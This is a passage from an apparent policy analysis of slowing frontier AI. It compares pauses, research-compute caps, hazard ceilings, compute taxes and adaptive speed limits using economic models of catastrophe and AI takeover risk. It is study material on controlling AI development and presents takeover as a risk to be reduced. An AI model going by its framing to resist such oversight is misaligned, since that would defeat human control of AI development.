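A pause trades time for safety. In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much money people should spend on safety. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which reduced gross domestic product (GDP) by nearly 4 percent, though Jones doesn't claim this response was optimal. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per capita.

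In his model, people live through a dangerous period of ten years and face a single extinction risk at the end of it. They can spend a share x of their income on reducing that risk, which becomes

q(x) = q₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)]

Here q₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, q₀ is 1 percent, half of that is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. He then runs 10 million simulations with risks between zero and 2 percent and a wide range of values for the other parameters. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk is low and spending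 does little. These calculations place no value on future generations. Valuing one future generation the size of the present one raises the average to 18.4 percent.

These shares look too high for the risks Jones assumes. By his own estimate, removing all of the removable risk in the baseline is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs 158 percent. The discrepancy arises because the model includes the safety benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. With the full cost included, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending 15.8 percent would be right for an initial risk of 10 percent, which it would lower to 6.7 percent. Jones's argument for large spending therefore holds for people who believe Toby Ord's estimate, but not for those who think the risk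 is 1 percent, unless safety research is more effective than he assumes or future generations count.

We can also compare spending with capping at an initial risk of 10 percent. The figures below assume γ = 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and growth of 2 percent without AI. Costs are in years of today's consumption, and the pause lowers the risk by 10 percent a year.

| Policy | Risk that remains | Cost if AI would raise growth to 3% | Cost if AI would raise growth to 10% |
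|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years | 6.7% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pause for just under four years | 6.7% | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Permanent ceiling that keeps growth at 2% | 0% | 5 | 16.7 |

The pause lowers extinction risk to 6.7 percent at less cost than spending does if AI adds little to growth, but at greater cost if AI adds a lot. A permanent ceiling removes three times as much risk as either, but costs about seven times as much as the pause. Each percentage point of extinction risk is worth over three years of consumption here, so all three policies are better than launching immediately with a 10 percent risk. The planner would continue the pause well beyond four years, because further reductions in risk are also worth their cost.

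Spending and pausing are also more closely linked than the table suggests. Safety research needs both money and time, and a pause without research leaves the risk unchanged. Jones ends by asking whether governments should fund safety research with a tax on AI chips, which would also slow the growth of compute.

### When the ceiling wins

Never launching beats every finite pause only if the launch risk stays above the now-or-never cutoff p* at every future date. This could happen, for example, if research can remove only part of the risk. If it could remove only half of a 10 percent risk, the remaining 5 percent would be just above the 4.9 percent cutoff for a planner with γ at 2 who expects AI to bring only faster growth. The same planner would launch if AI also doubled lifespans, because the cutoff would then be 29 percent.

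Safety research could also reduce the risk too slowly. As people get richer without AI, they have less to gain from it, so the cutoff falls too, by about 2 percent a year if γ is 2 and growth is 2 percent. If the risk starts above the cutoff and falls more slowly than that, it never drops below the cutoff. Longer lives would again weaken this argument.

For a planner who cares only about humanity's long-run survival, the background hazard under the ceiling would also have to fall towards zero fast enough.

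The remaining argument for a permanent ceiling is that people might end a pause too early. In the models, the pause ends when the risk falls to q*, so it is a conditional ceiling that depends on evidence rather than a date. If commercial or political pressure would end the pause while the risk was still 8 percent, a planner with a cutoff of 4.9 percent should prefer a ceiling that nobody can lift. Bostrom fears the opposite failure, in which people decide "not today" at each new launch date until a temporary pause becomes permanent. If developers keep accumulating compute during a pause, the AI that follows may also be more dangerous than the one researchers had prepared for.

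## What does a limit on research compute do when AI speeds up AI research?

The pause models treat the next generation of AI as a single gamble, but a laboratory would more likely reach it through a series of stronger AI systems, each helping to build the next. Gan models this process month by month to compare a cap on research compute with a pause, a hazard ceiling or more safety research.

### The takeoff model

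Capability, F, is 0 when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone known as the Automated Coder. It is 1 when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The laboratory's stock of compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. A share x goes to capability research, a share s to safety research, and the rest to customers. Capability rises at the rate

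Ḟ = φ(F) × √(xK)

so four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. The function φ(F) captures the help that AI gives to AI research. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

Ṡ = σ × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

where 0.05 is the usual safety share and σ is the monthly gain at that share. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff also learn from the models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so putting all compute into safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

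The catastrophe hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month at a given capability, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion.

Gan assumes that at full speed half of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Gan takes the main judgments about timing and danger from the AI Futures Project, which supposes, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that good regulation lowers that chance to 40 percent. The Project also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up, so Gan limits the delay in reaching any level of capability to 12 months. To fit σ, Gan treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a one-year pause at the start with compute frozen, which implies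 that safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. Gan also assumes that half of the danger is state hazard and that three quarters of it lies in the upper half of the capability range.

These inputs are judgments rather than estimates. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk would make the changes reported below smaller but would not reverse them, because it reduces every hazard by the same factor.

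Research speeds up 28-fold over the 18 months, and the laboratory crosses the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. By the end, the hazard is so high that one more month at that level would bring a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Why a cap can raise the risk

Suppose that safety research achieves nothing, so S stays at zero. Adding up the danger by level of capability gives

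H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where t′(F) is the time spent per unit of capability. Speed affects only the first term, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accounting of state hazard.

A research-share cap that lowers x from x₀ divides research speed by M = √(x₀/x). If the laboratory would have reached some level of capability in month t₀, it now gets there in month t, where

2^(t/12) − 1 = M × (2^(t₀/12) − 1)

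The gap between t and t₀ widens at every level, so the laboratory spends longer at each one. It therefore accumulates more state hazard, while the step hazard stays the same. If safety research doesn't work, a constant cap raises the total risk whatever the shape of h.

Gan applies this to the AI Futures Project's proposal for minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. With 25 percent of compute for safety research and 7.7 percent for capability research, M is about 2.5 and the takeoff ends in month 30, which uses up the permitted year of delay. The cumulative state hazard rises from 0.69 to 0.93 and the step hazard stays at 0.69, so the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent.

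The increase is fairly small because the cap causes most of its delay early. Under the formula, the capped laboratory is 11 months behind by the middle of the capability range and falls only about one more month behind in the dangerous upper half. Another proposal would let developers use only older models for AI research. To produce the same one-year delay, the models would have to be 21 months old, and most of the delay would come at the end. If safety research had no effect, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points.

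### How well does safety research have to work?

At the fitted productivity, the same minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 16 percent. Gan repeats the calculation for ten versions of safety research. In two, safety research is less productive, in another only half of its results carry over to stronger models, and in another it also speeds up capability research. Across the ten versions, the reduction ranges from 15 to 71 percentage points.

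Minimum shares do two things, however. They slow capability research, and they give safety research five times its usual share. Recalculating with Gan's formulas separates the effects:

| Rule | Research share | Safety share | End of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | month 18 | 75% |
| Cap on research only | 7.7% | 5% | month 30 | 47% |
| More safety research only | 50% | 25% | month 18 | 46% |
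| Both | 7.7% | 25% | month 30 | 16% |

The cap works without extra safety compute because it gives the existing researchers another year. Taking the compute from customers has about the same effect without delaying anything.

The cap alone lowers the risk only if a month of ordinary safety research removes more than about 1.5 percent of later hazard, roughly a sixth of the fitted rate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by the same author, finds a break-even point of 16 percent of the fitted productivity for a small cut in research, which is almost the same. Nobody has measured safety research in these units. Someone who thinks today's methods will fail completely on much stronger models should expect a constant cap to do harm, unless it leads to something more durable.

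Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the rapid takeoff by a year. They say the cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up a lasting policy. In Gan's formula, cutting the share from Larsen and Dean's illustrative 64 percent to 15 percent delays the end of the takeoff by nine months.

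### Fixing the dates or fixing the danger

The equation for capability includes neither safety knowledge nor the hazard, so a rule on compute shares, unlike a hazard ceiling, fixes when progress happens. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 a month for each of three companies. A company that reaches its limit slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research.

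| Productivity of safety research (fitted = 1) | Delay, hazard ceiling | Catastrophe, hazard ceiling | Delay, minimum shares | Catastrophe, minimum shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| ½ | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| ¼ | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

In each row, Gan rescales the hazard so that full speed still means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When safety research is weak, a limit on danger then makes catastrophe more likely than having no limit, because the laboratory spends years close to the maximum danger allowed in any one month. If the hazard functions stay fixed instead, the ceiling lowers the risk from 94 to 88 percent at half the fitted productivity, but still raises it slightly at a quarter of it.

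If safety research yields nothing, the hazard ceiling permanently stops development. By Gan's formulas, the stop would come just short of the middle of the capability range, where the state hazard alone reaches the ceiling. The hazard would stay at 0.049 a month, which gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within 14 months. The regulator would also have to order the laboratory to retire its best AI model, which Gan's model doesn't allow because it assumes that capability never falls.

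The AI Futures Project prefers limits based on assessed risk to constant compute shares. It objects that constant shares gain time while capability is low, although time is worth more later, as Bostrom also argues. Gan's results support this only where safety research improves a great deal during the takeoff. In the main scenario, the hazard ceiling lowers the risk by 11 points and minimum shares lower it by 59. If the productivity of safety research triples during the takeoff, the reductions are 65 and 63 points. If safety research benefits from the total amount of compute and not just its share, they are 74 and 71 points.

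Gan's version of the ceiling also assumes a poor way of complying, because the laboratory shifts no compute until it reaches the limit, even though it could prepare earlier.

### Learn, then replay

Without safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. S must reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05, to bring the hazard down to the ceiling. With all compute in safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The takeoff may last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 extra months permitted. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

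Gan proposes a policy that comes close to this theoretical minimum. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and leaves capability at the Automated Coder level. Its compute quadruples over that year, so 12.5 percent of the new total equals half of the original amount. The laboratory then puts that 12.5 percent into capability research and the rest into safety, and follows the full-speed path exactly one year late.

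Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The remaining chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that bound and 2 percent at the fitted value. Nobody has shown whether some other policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

Customers receive nothing until month 30. They lose all the value of the first two years' services but only 13 percent over five years, because the models that arrive afterwards are much better and run on far more compute. If the regulator knows that productivity is at least the fitted value, a version that reduces this five-year loss to 4.1 percent, with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, is enough. In that version, the laboratory learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers.

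The cost estimate depends on compute doubling every six months even while the laboratory has no customers. A company with no sales for two and a half years would struggle to pay for this growth. If investors stopped funding new data centres, the laboratory could not catch up as planned.

The policy also depends on early research remaining useful. If half of the knowledge were lost on the way to the strongest models, the policy would need productivity 1.07 times the fitted value, so it would fail in the main scenario. If half of the knowledge fades and productivity also triples, the best time to start a 12-month pause devoted partly to safety moves from month 0 to month 9, but waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

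*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. Gan's 2 percent, however, comes from productivity fitted to the group's own example, in which safety measures remove about 63 percent of the cumulative hazard. Under the replay policy, they must remove more than 98 percent. The model assumes that each month of research removes the same proportion of the hazard, however much researchers have already learned. If the remaining problems are harder, the 2 percent is too optimistic.

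### Pausing while compute grows

An early pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything from it. During a 12-month pause at the start, compute quadruples, so the laboratory resumes at twice its former research speed. It finishes only 5.2 months late and passes through the dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. Waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the first model is fairly safe, while the faster passage removes 0.201. Together, these changes lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points.

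A late pause raises the total risk because it keeps a dangerous model in use. Gan finds that, with no learning, a 12-month pause has this effect if it starts after month 12.8. Starting it in month 15 adds 7.7 points to the risk.

The advantage of an early pause comes from what others call a compute overhang, the unused compute that speeds up progress once a pause ends. The AI Futures Project regards this as a danger and warns of a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapses. Gan's result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If step hazard instead rises with the square of speed, and the full-speed path is as dangerous as before, the cumulative step hazard after the pause increases from 0.69 to 0.98. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 78 percent, higher than without the pause. A regulator who worries about an overhang should therefore also limit the speed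 of research after the pause. The replay policy does this by cutting the research share as compute grows.

### Who should give up the compute?

Compute for more safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. The companion paper compares how much danger each option removes for a given loss of services. Its main comparison limits that loss to 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during the takeoff.

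If customers give up a constant share of compute, this budget raises safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of the laboratory's compute and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of the budget early lowers the chance to 51 percent, and neither schedule delays any advance in capability. With early spending, the laboratory starts with over a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, and customers lose less because the early models are weaker and compute is scarcer.

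Taking a unit of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers, because it also gives researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the takeoff is over. The larger the share of compute they would receive then, the more they lose from the delay. Slowing research is better if that share would be below 63.5 percent, for example if it stayed at 45 percent. If it would be higher, such as 95 percent, it is better to take compute from customers now.

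The answer also depends on how much compute research uses today. When research uses more than about 64 percent, each percentage point taken from it causes less delay, so it should give up compute even if customers could use all the compute that research frees later. The companion paper reports from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent. Different assumptions about how quickly extra services lose value can also reverse the result.

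### Stopping for good

Every policy in Gan's model eventually reaches the end of the takeoff. The model assumes that laboratories obey the rules and regulators can measure the hazard, and it represents the rival only as a 12-month deadline. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research, and that the United States could therefore accept a longer delay. Gan studies races and agreements in separate papers.

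A permanent stop is not among the cases modeled, but the same equations give an estimate of its effect. If development ends at the Automated Coder and safety research continues at its usual share, the hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls by 8.3 percent each month. The cumulative hazard over all time is then 0.00235/0.086, or 0.027, which means a 2.7 percent chance of catastrophe.

Stopping later, in the middle of the capability range, is far more dangerous. By then the laboratory has accumulated a quarter of the full-speed hazard, and the model it keeps using has a state hazard of 0.053 a month. Even with continued safety research, the total chance of catastrophe is 62 percent. If safety research does nothing, the laboratory will have accumulated as much hazard after 20 months as it would have by finishing at full speed. If it stopped at the Automated Coder, this would take 49 years.

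The early stop's risk is no lower than the replay policy's 2 percent, but its figure covers a longer period. Gan's main scenario assumes that danger disappears when the takeoff ends, perhaps because an expert AI under human control can align its successors, whereas the figures for a permanent stop include danger indefinitely. The table therefore extends the replay policy indefinitely too, with safety research at its usual share after the takeoff.

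| Policy | Fitted productivity | 0.69 of the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent stop at the Automated Coder | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Learn, then replay, if danger ends with the takeoff | 2% | 8% |
| Learn, then replay, if the state hazard continues | 5% | 39% |

The permanent stop is therefore about ten times safer if the strongest models remain dangerous and safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan's fitted value. But it gives up everything more capable AI could provide, and protects people only if everyone else stops too.

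## Does not knowing the hazard favour a fixed limit?

The models so far assume that the planner knows the catastrophe hazard. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from almost zero to almost one, and some people see that disagreement as a reason to set a fixed limit. Whether they are right depends on what the regulator doesn't know, and on whether time or experience will reveal it.

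### What the estimates measure

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. A second group, asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent. A third group, asked only about the next 100 years, gave 5 percent. Losing control is just one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should not be higher than the first, and the researchers' estimates were evidently not firm.

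The answers also depend on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2 percent to the first question, over three times the median. It also reports that the audience at an event at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent to nearly the same question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy at 99 percent and Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

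Forecasters also disagree. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no other catastrophe comes before advanced AI. It put the chance of transformative AI by then at 81 percent, so if a takeover requires such AI, the risk once it exists is about 31 percent. The AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent applies only to a full-speed takeoff. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while sceptics, mostly people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find out why they disagreed, but neither changed its estimate much.

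None of these people estimated how the danger changes with compute, which is what a ceiling depends on. Suppose that Samotsvety's 25 percent, a cumulative hazard of 0.29, is entirely a step hazard that would cause extinction. In the earlier model, with consumption proportional to the tenth root of compute and γ at 2, the same 25 percent leads to very different ceilings:

| Where the danger lies | Where the planner stops |
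|---|---|
| Evenly over the next three tenfold increases in compute | today's compute |
| Evenly over the next ten tenfold increases | about 12 times today's compute |
| Entirely in the third tenfold increase | 100 times today's compute |

### A tax or a cap?

A regulator who is unsure of the right amount of compute could cap it or tax it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which rule does better when the regulator has to commit before knowing everything. After the regulator commits, firms discover how valuable the activity is to them. A cap fixes the quantity whatever they discover, while a tax lets them do more if the activity proves more valuable.

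Applied to compute, let b be the rate at which the marginal benefit of compute falls, d the rate at which its marginal damage rises, and s² the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal benefit. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

Δ = s²(b − d)/(2b²)

The cap is better when d is larger than b, that is, when marginal damage rises more steeply than marginal benefit falls.

Suppose the regulator expects the marginal benefit of compute to be 20 − q billion dollars at q units, but the true figure is equally likely to be $4 billion higher or lower. Marginal damage is $10 billion at 10 units, so the regulator either caps compute at 10 units or taxes it at $10 billion per unit. Under the tax, developers use 14 units if the benefit is higher than expected and 6 if it is lower. Losses are measured against the ideal amount of compute, in billions of dollars.

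| | Marginal damage rises by 0.2 per unit | Marginal damage rises by 3 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal amount, high or low benefit | 13.3 or 6.7 | 11 or 9 |
| Loss under the tax | 0.3 | 18 |
| Loss under the cap | 6.7 | 2 |

Not knowing the hazard isn't by itself a reason to prefer a cap to a tax, because uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula. If compute turns out to be more dangerous than the regulator thought, developers have no reason to change how much they use under either rule, so the tax and the cap err by the same amount.

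Weitzman notes an exception when errors about benefit and damage are positively correlated. More capable models could easily prove both more valuable and more dangerous than expected. If marginal damage in the left-hand case rises or falls by 4 billion along with marginal benefit, the ideal amount is 10 units either way. The cap is then exactly right, and the tax loses 9.6 billion because it lets developers expand when expansion is most dangerous.

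Without that link, the hazard has to rise very steeply to justify a cap. In the earlier model of a state hazard, with γ = 2, marginal damage rises faster than marginal benefit falls only if the hazard elasticity is above about 2.1. A hazard that rises in proportion to compute would favour a tax.

A cap is the ideal policy if models are harmless below some threshold and disastrous above it, and the regulator knows where that threshold lies. But if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 15 units, each extra unit in that range adds 10 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Expected marginal damage is then flat over the range, so the tax is better according to the formula.

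Weitzman gave another reason to prefer caps, which applies when the regulator doesn't know the slopes either. If marginal benefit hardly falls as compute grows, a tax that is slightly too low leads to far more compute than the regulator intended. The loss can be enormous, whereas a tax rarely beats a cap by as much. Weitzman concluded that planners would often prefer quantities because they are better for "avoiding very bad planning mistakes".

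For carbon dioxide, economists usually favour taxes. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that five or ten years of emissions add a tiny fraction to the stock in the atmosphere, so marginal damage barely changes over that time. This reasoning doesn't carry over to training compute, which would multiply by about 3,000 in five years if it grew fivefold a year. Weitzman also points out that a well-chosen combination of instruments does at least as well as either alone. A regulator could tax compute and set a cap well above the level it expects.

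### Learning by waiting

In Weitzman's model, the regulator sets a rule and keeps it for some time. If better information is coming, waiting has option value, because the planner can still go ahead later but may not be able to undo a step already taken.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the next tenfold increase in compute carries a 15 percent risk of extinction, and that otherwise it is harmless. The average risk is 3 percent, below the 3.8 percent that the planner in the earlier model accepts, so a planner who will never learn more goes ahead. A planner who expects to learn whether the increase is dangerous should wait to find out, and proceed only if it is harmless. With γ at 1, a discount rate of 2 percent and no danger during the wait, waiting is worthwhile even if the answer takes 72 years.

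Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this idea in an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Society learns about this risk simply as time passes without a disaster. In their example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent.

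The planner therefore adopts the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm, and speeds up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Under the model's formula, 29 percent of sectors have switched after 30 years at the lower growth rate, but only 14 percent at the higher rate.

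In this model, a better technology calls for more caution because the damage grows with its capabilities, and because waiting a few years sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. As long as nothing goes wrong, confidence keeps growing and every sector eventually adopts the technology, so the model supports a slow start but not a permanent ceiling.

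Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to bar it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. A limit on training compute cannot target particular sectors in this way, because the same model may be used in both schools and power stations.

### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), objects that regulators may learn little just by waiting. Gans's model has two periods, and people can discover harm only by using the AI. The more widely they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover a problem before the second.

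Suppose that harmful AI does four times as much damage as useful AI does good, and that the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, the planner adopts AI if the chance that it is harmful is below 25 percent. If using the AI reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then abandon it, the limit rises to 39 percent under Gans's equations, because the planner will accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether to keep using the AI in the second.

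If people cannot abandon the AI once they adopt it, the chance to learn from using it leads optimistic planners to adopt less and pessimistic planners to adopt more. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent would adopt AI fully without learning, but cuts first-period adoption to 69 percent if experience can inform a later decision. A planner who puts it at 28 percent would refuse AI without learning, but adopts it at 42 percent of full scale with learning. When information comes from laboratory tests instead of use, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the pessimistic planner has no reason to adopt AI in order to learn.

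The two papers give different advice on speed mainly because they differ on where information comes from. Gans's opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause.

For extinction, Gans's mechanism works only if there is some warning before the catastrophe. The experiment is worthwhile because people can use what they learn in the model's second period, which they can't do if they died in the first. Gans is mostly concerned with lesser harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, for which the argument is strong. Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster also leaves survivors, and their planner is risk-neutral, so neither paper settles how to treat a hazard that might kill everyone. Gradually increasing compute could teach regulators more than a long wait if smaller failures come first, but small experiments with today's models won't reveal any dangerous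 abilities that appear only in larger ones.

### When the developer knows more

Both papers assume the planner sees whatever can be learned about the hazard. In practice, the developer usually learns it first and has reasons to keep going. The best formal argument for a hard cap starts from this problem.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer who chooses how far to take a technology. The level could be the number of operations used in training, and nobody can lower it once it has risen. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer privately learns which as the level rises. Given the same belief about whether the technology is harmful, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because others would suffer much of the harm. The regulator sets a tax schedule without knowing what the developer will learn,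 or how fast, and judges each schedule by its result under the worst possible learning process.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guarantee by charging the developer a fixed fee to take part, adding no further tax up to a quota, and forbidding anything beyond it. A developer who stops before the quota must have had bad enough news that the regulator would want to stop too. A tax on each extra unit would only distort the signal that stopping gives.

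The quota stops both a developer with excellent evidence of safety and one who is barely confident enough to continue, because the regulator can't tell them apart. Without a quota, the worst case for the regulator is a learning process in which bad news could arrive at any moment, and its absence keeps the developer just optimistic enough to go on. If the technology is harmful, the developer may take it very far before finding out. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses can grow without limit as the maximum possible level of development rises. Under the quota, the regulator always does at least as well as if the developer had learned nothing.

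The quota remains the best rule when the developer chooses how much to spend on learning, and when the regulator doesn't know how much the developer stands to gain. But it doesn't protect against being wrong about the hazard. The regulator and the developer start with the same known probability that the technology is harmful, and the quota is the level that would maximise their combined expected payoff if nobody learned more.

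One of their examples shows how much depends on that starting probability. Each unit of development brings the developer and society a gain of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 1 if it is harmful. Harmful technology also costs society half the square of the level reached. Using the estimates of AI catastrophe as the chance that the technology is harmful gives these quotas:

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Quota, in units of development |
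|---|---|
| 0.12% | about 1,660 |
| 5% | 36 |
| 10% | 16 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 75% | 0 |

The theorem implies that a regulator should use a hard quota, but it does not determine the quota's level. People who agree on the form of the rule could disagree about the level by a factor of several hundred.

### A limit that moves

The fixed quota is right only while the regulator learns nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who say they do not want to hold up progress forever, prove that a regulator who does learn should raise or lower the quota based on its own evidence, not the developer's claims. Independent testing is therefore valuable because it gives the regulator evidence for adjusting the quota.

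*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by using with learning by waiting. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows and what it expects to learn, and the developer may go no further than that. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit and prove that it gives the best guarantee whatever the developer learns privately and however inclined it is to take risks. A fixed ceiling is the special case in which the regulator learns nothing from use or from waiting.

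The adaptive limit is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never reaches a point where it would prefer a different rule. A fixed ceiling generally lacks this property, since a regulator who had promised a permanent ceiling and then found larger models to be safe would want to break the promise, and developers would know it. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule that is time-consistent and has the best guarantee.

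This argument assumes that future regulators will still want what is best for society. A planner who fears that regulators will give in to commercial pressure might choose a ceiling that nobody can lift. That rule does worse in the model, but it protects against a failure that the model leaves out.

In their closing discussion, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They write that, with hindsight, the request "seems premature" because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and further scaling has taught people a lot.

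They are right that developers and regulators learned things from larger models that they could not have learned from GPT-4. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because in Gan's main scenario three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range. Someone who started out thinking that this scenario and completely safe AI were equally likely would still give the scenario a 41 percent chance after AI had passed safely through the lower half. A precaution can also be reasonable even if the disaster it guards against never happens. The stronger criticism of the letter would be that six months was too short to learn much by waiting.

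### Is the worst case the right standard?

The case for worst-case reasoning is that nobody can defend a precise probability. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply it to what developers will learn, which regulators know little about. Extending it to the hazard would be much harder to justify. If the regulator refuses to rule out a 75 percent chance of harm, however weak the evidence for it, the quota in the example above is zero. The same reasoning could also lead the regulator to reject a ceiling, because in the worst case without advanced AI, people might die in a pandemic that it would have prevented.

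Suppose the regulator in the example knows the chance of harm is either 5 percent or 25 percent, but not which. Preparing for the worse of the two gives a quota of 4 units, and treating them as equally likely gives 9.3. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible loss from choosing the wrong quota, gives 13.9 because it also counts being too strict with a fairly safe technology as a mistake. All three standards recommend a limit, but the highest limit is more than three times the lowest.

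Averaging is the most reasonable of these for a regulator who has some evidence, as long as it counts the full loss from extinction. It still gives weight to the 25 percent possibility, which lowers the quota from 36 to 9.3. Worst-case reasoning is easier to defend as a safeguard against the developer's private optimism, when the regulator has little information and a clear conflict of interest to worry about.

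Better evidence would help more than any of these standards. In the example, learning the correct probability before setting the quota would raise the quota's expected value from 6.5 to 17.2. But such evidence may come slowly. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 1 percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them. If regulators learn at that pace, an adaptive limit could stay close to its starting level for years.

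## How much growth would a ceiling on training compute cost?

The planner's choice of a ceiling depends on how much people gain from larger models as well as on the hazard. The earlier calculation assumed that the elasticity of consumption to training compute, a, is 0.1, which means that ten times as much compute raises consumption by 26 percent. Experiments and surveys suggest that a is far below 0.1 today, but growth models give reasons to expect it to rise as AI takes over more work.

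### Replacing labour task by task

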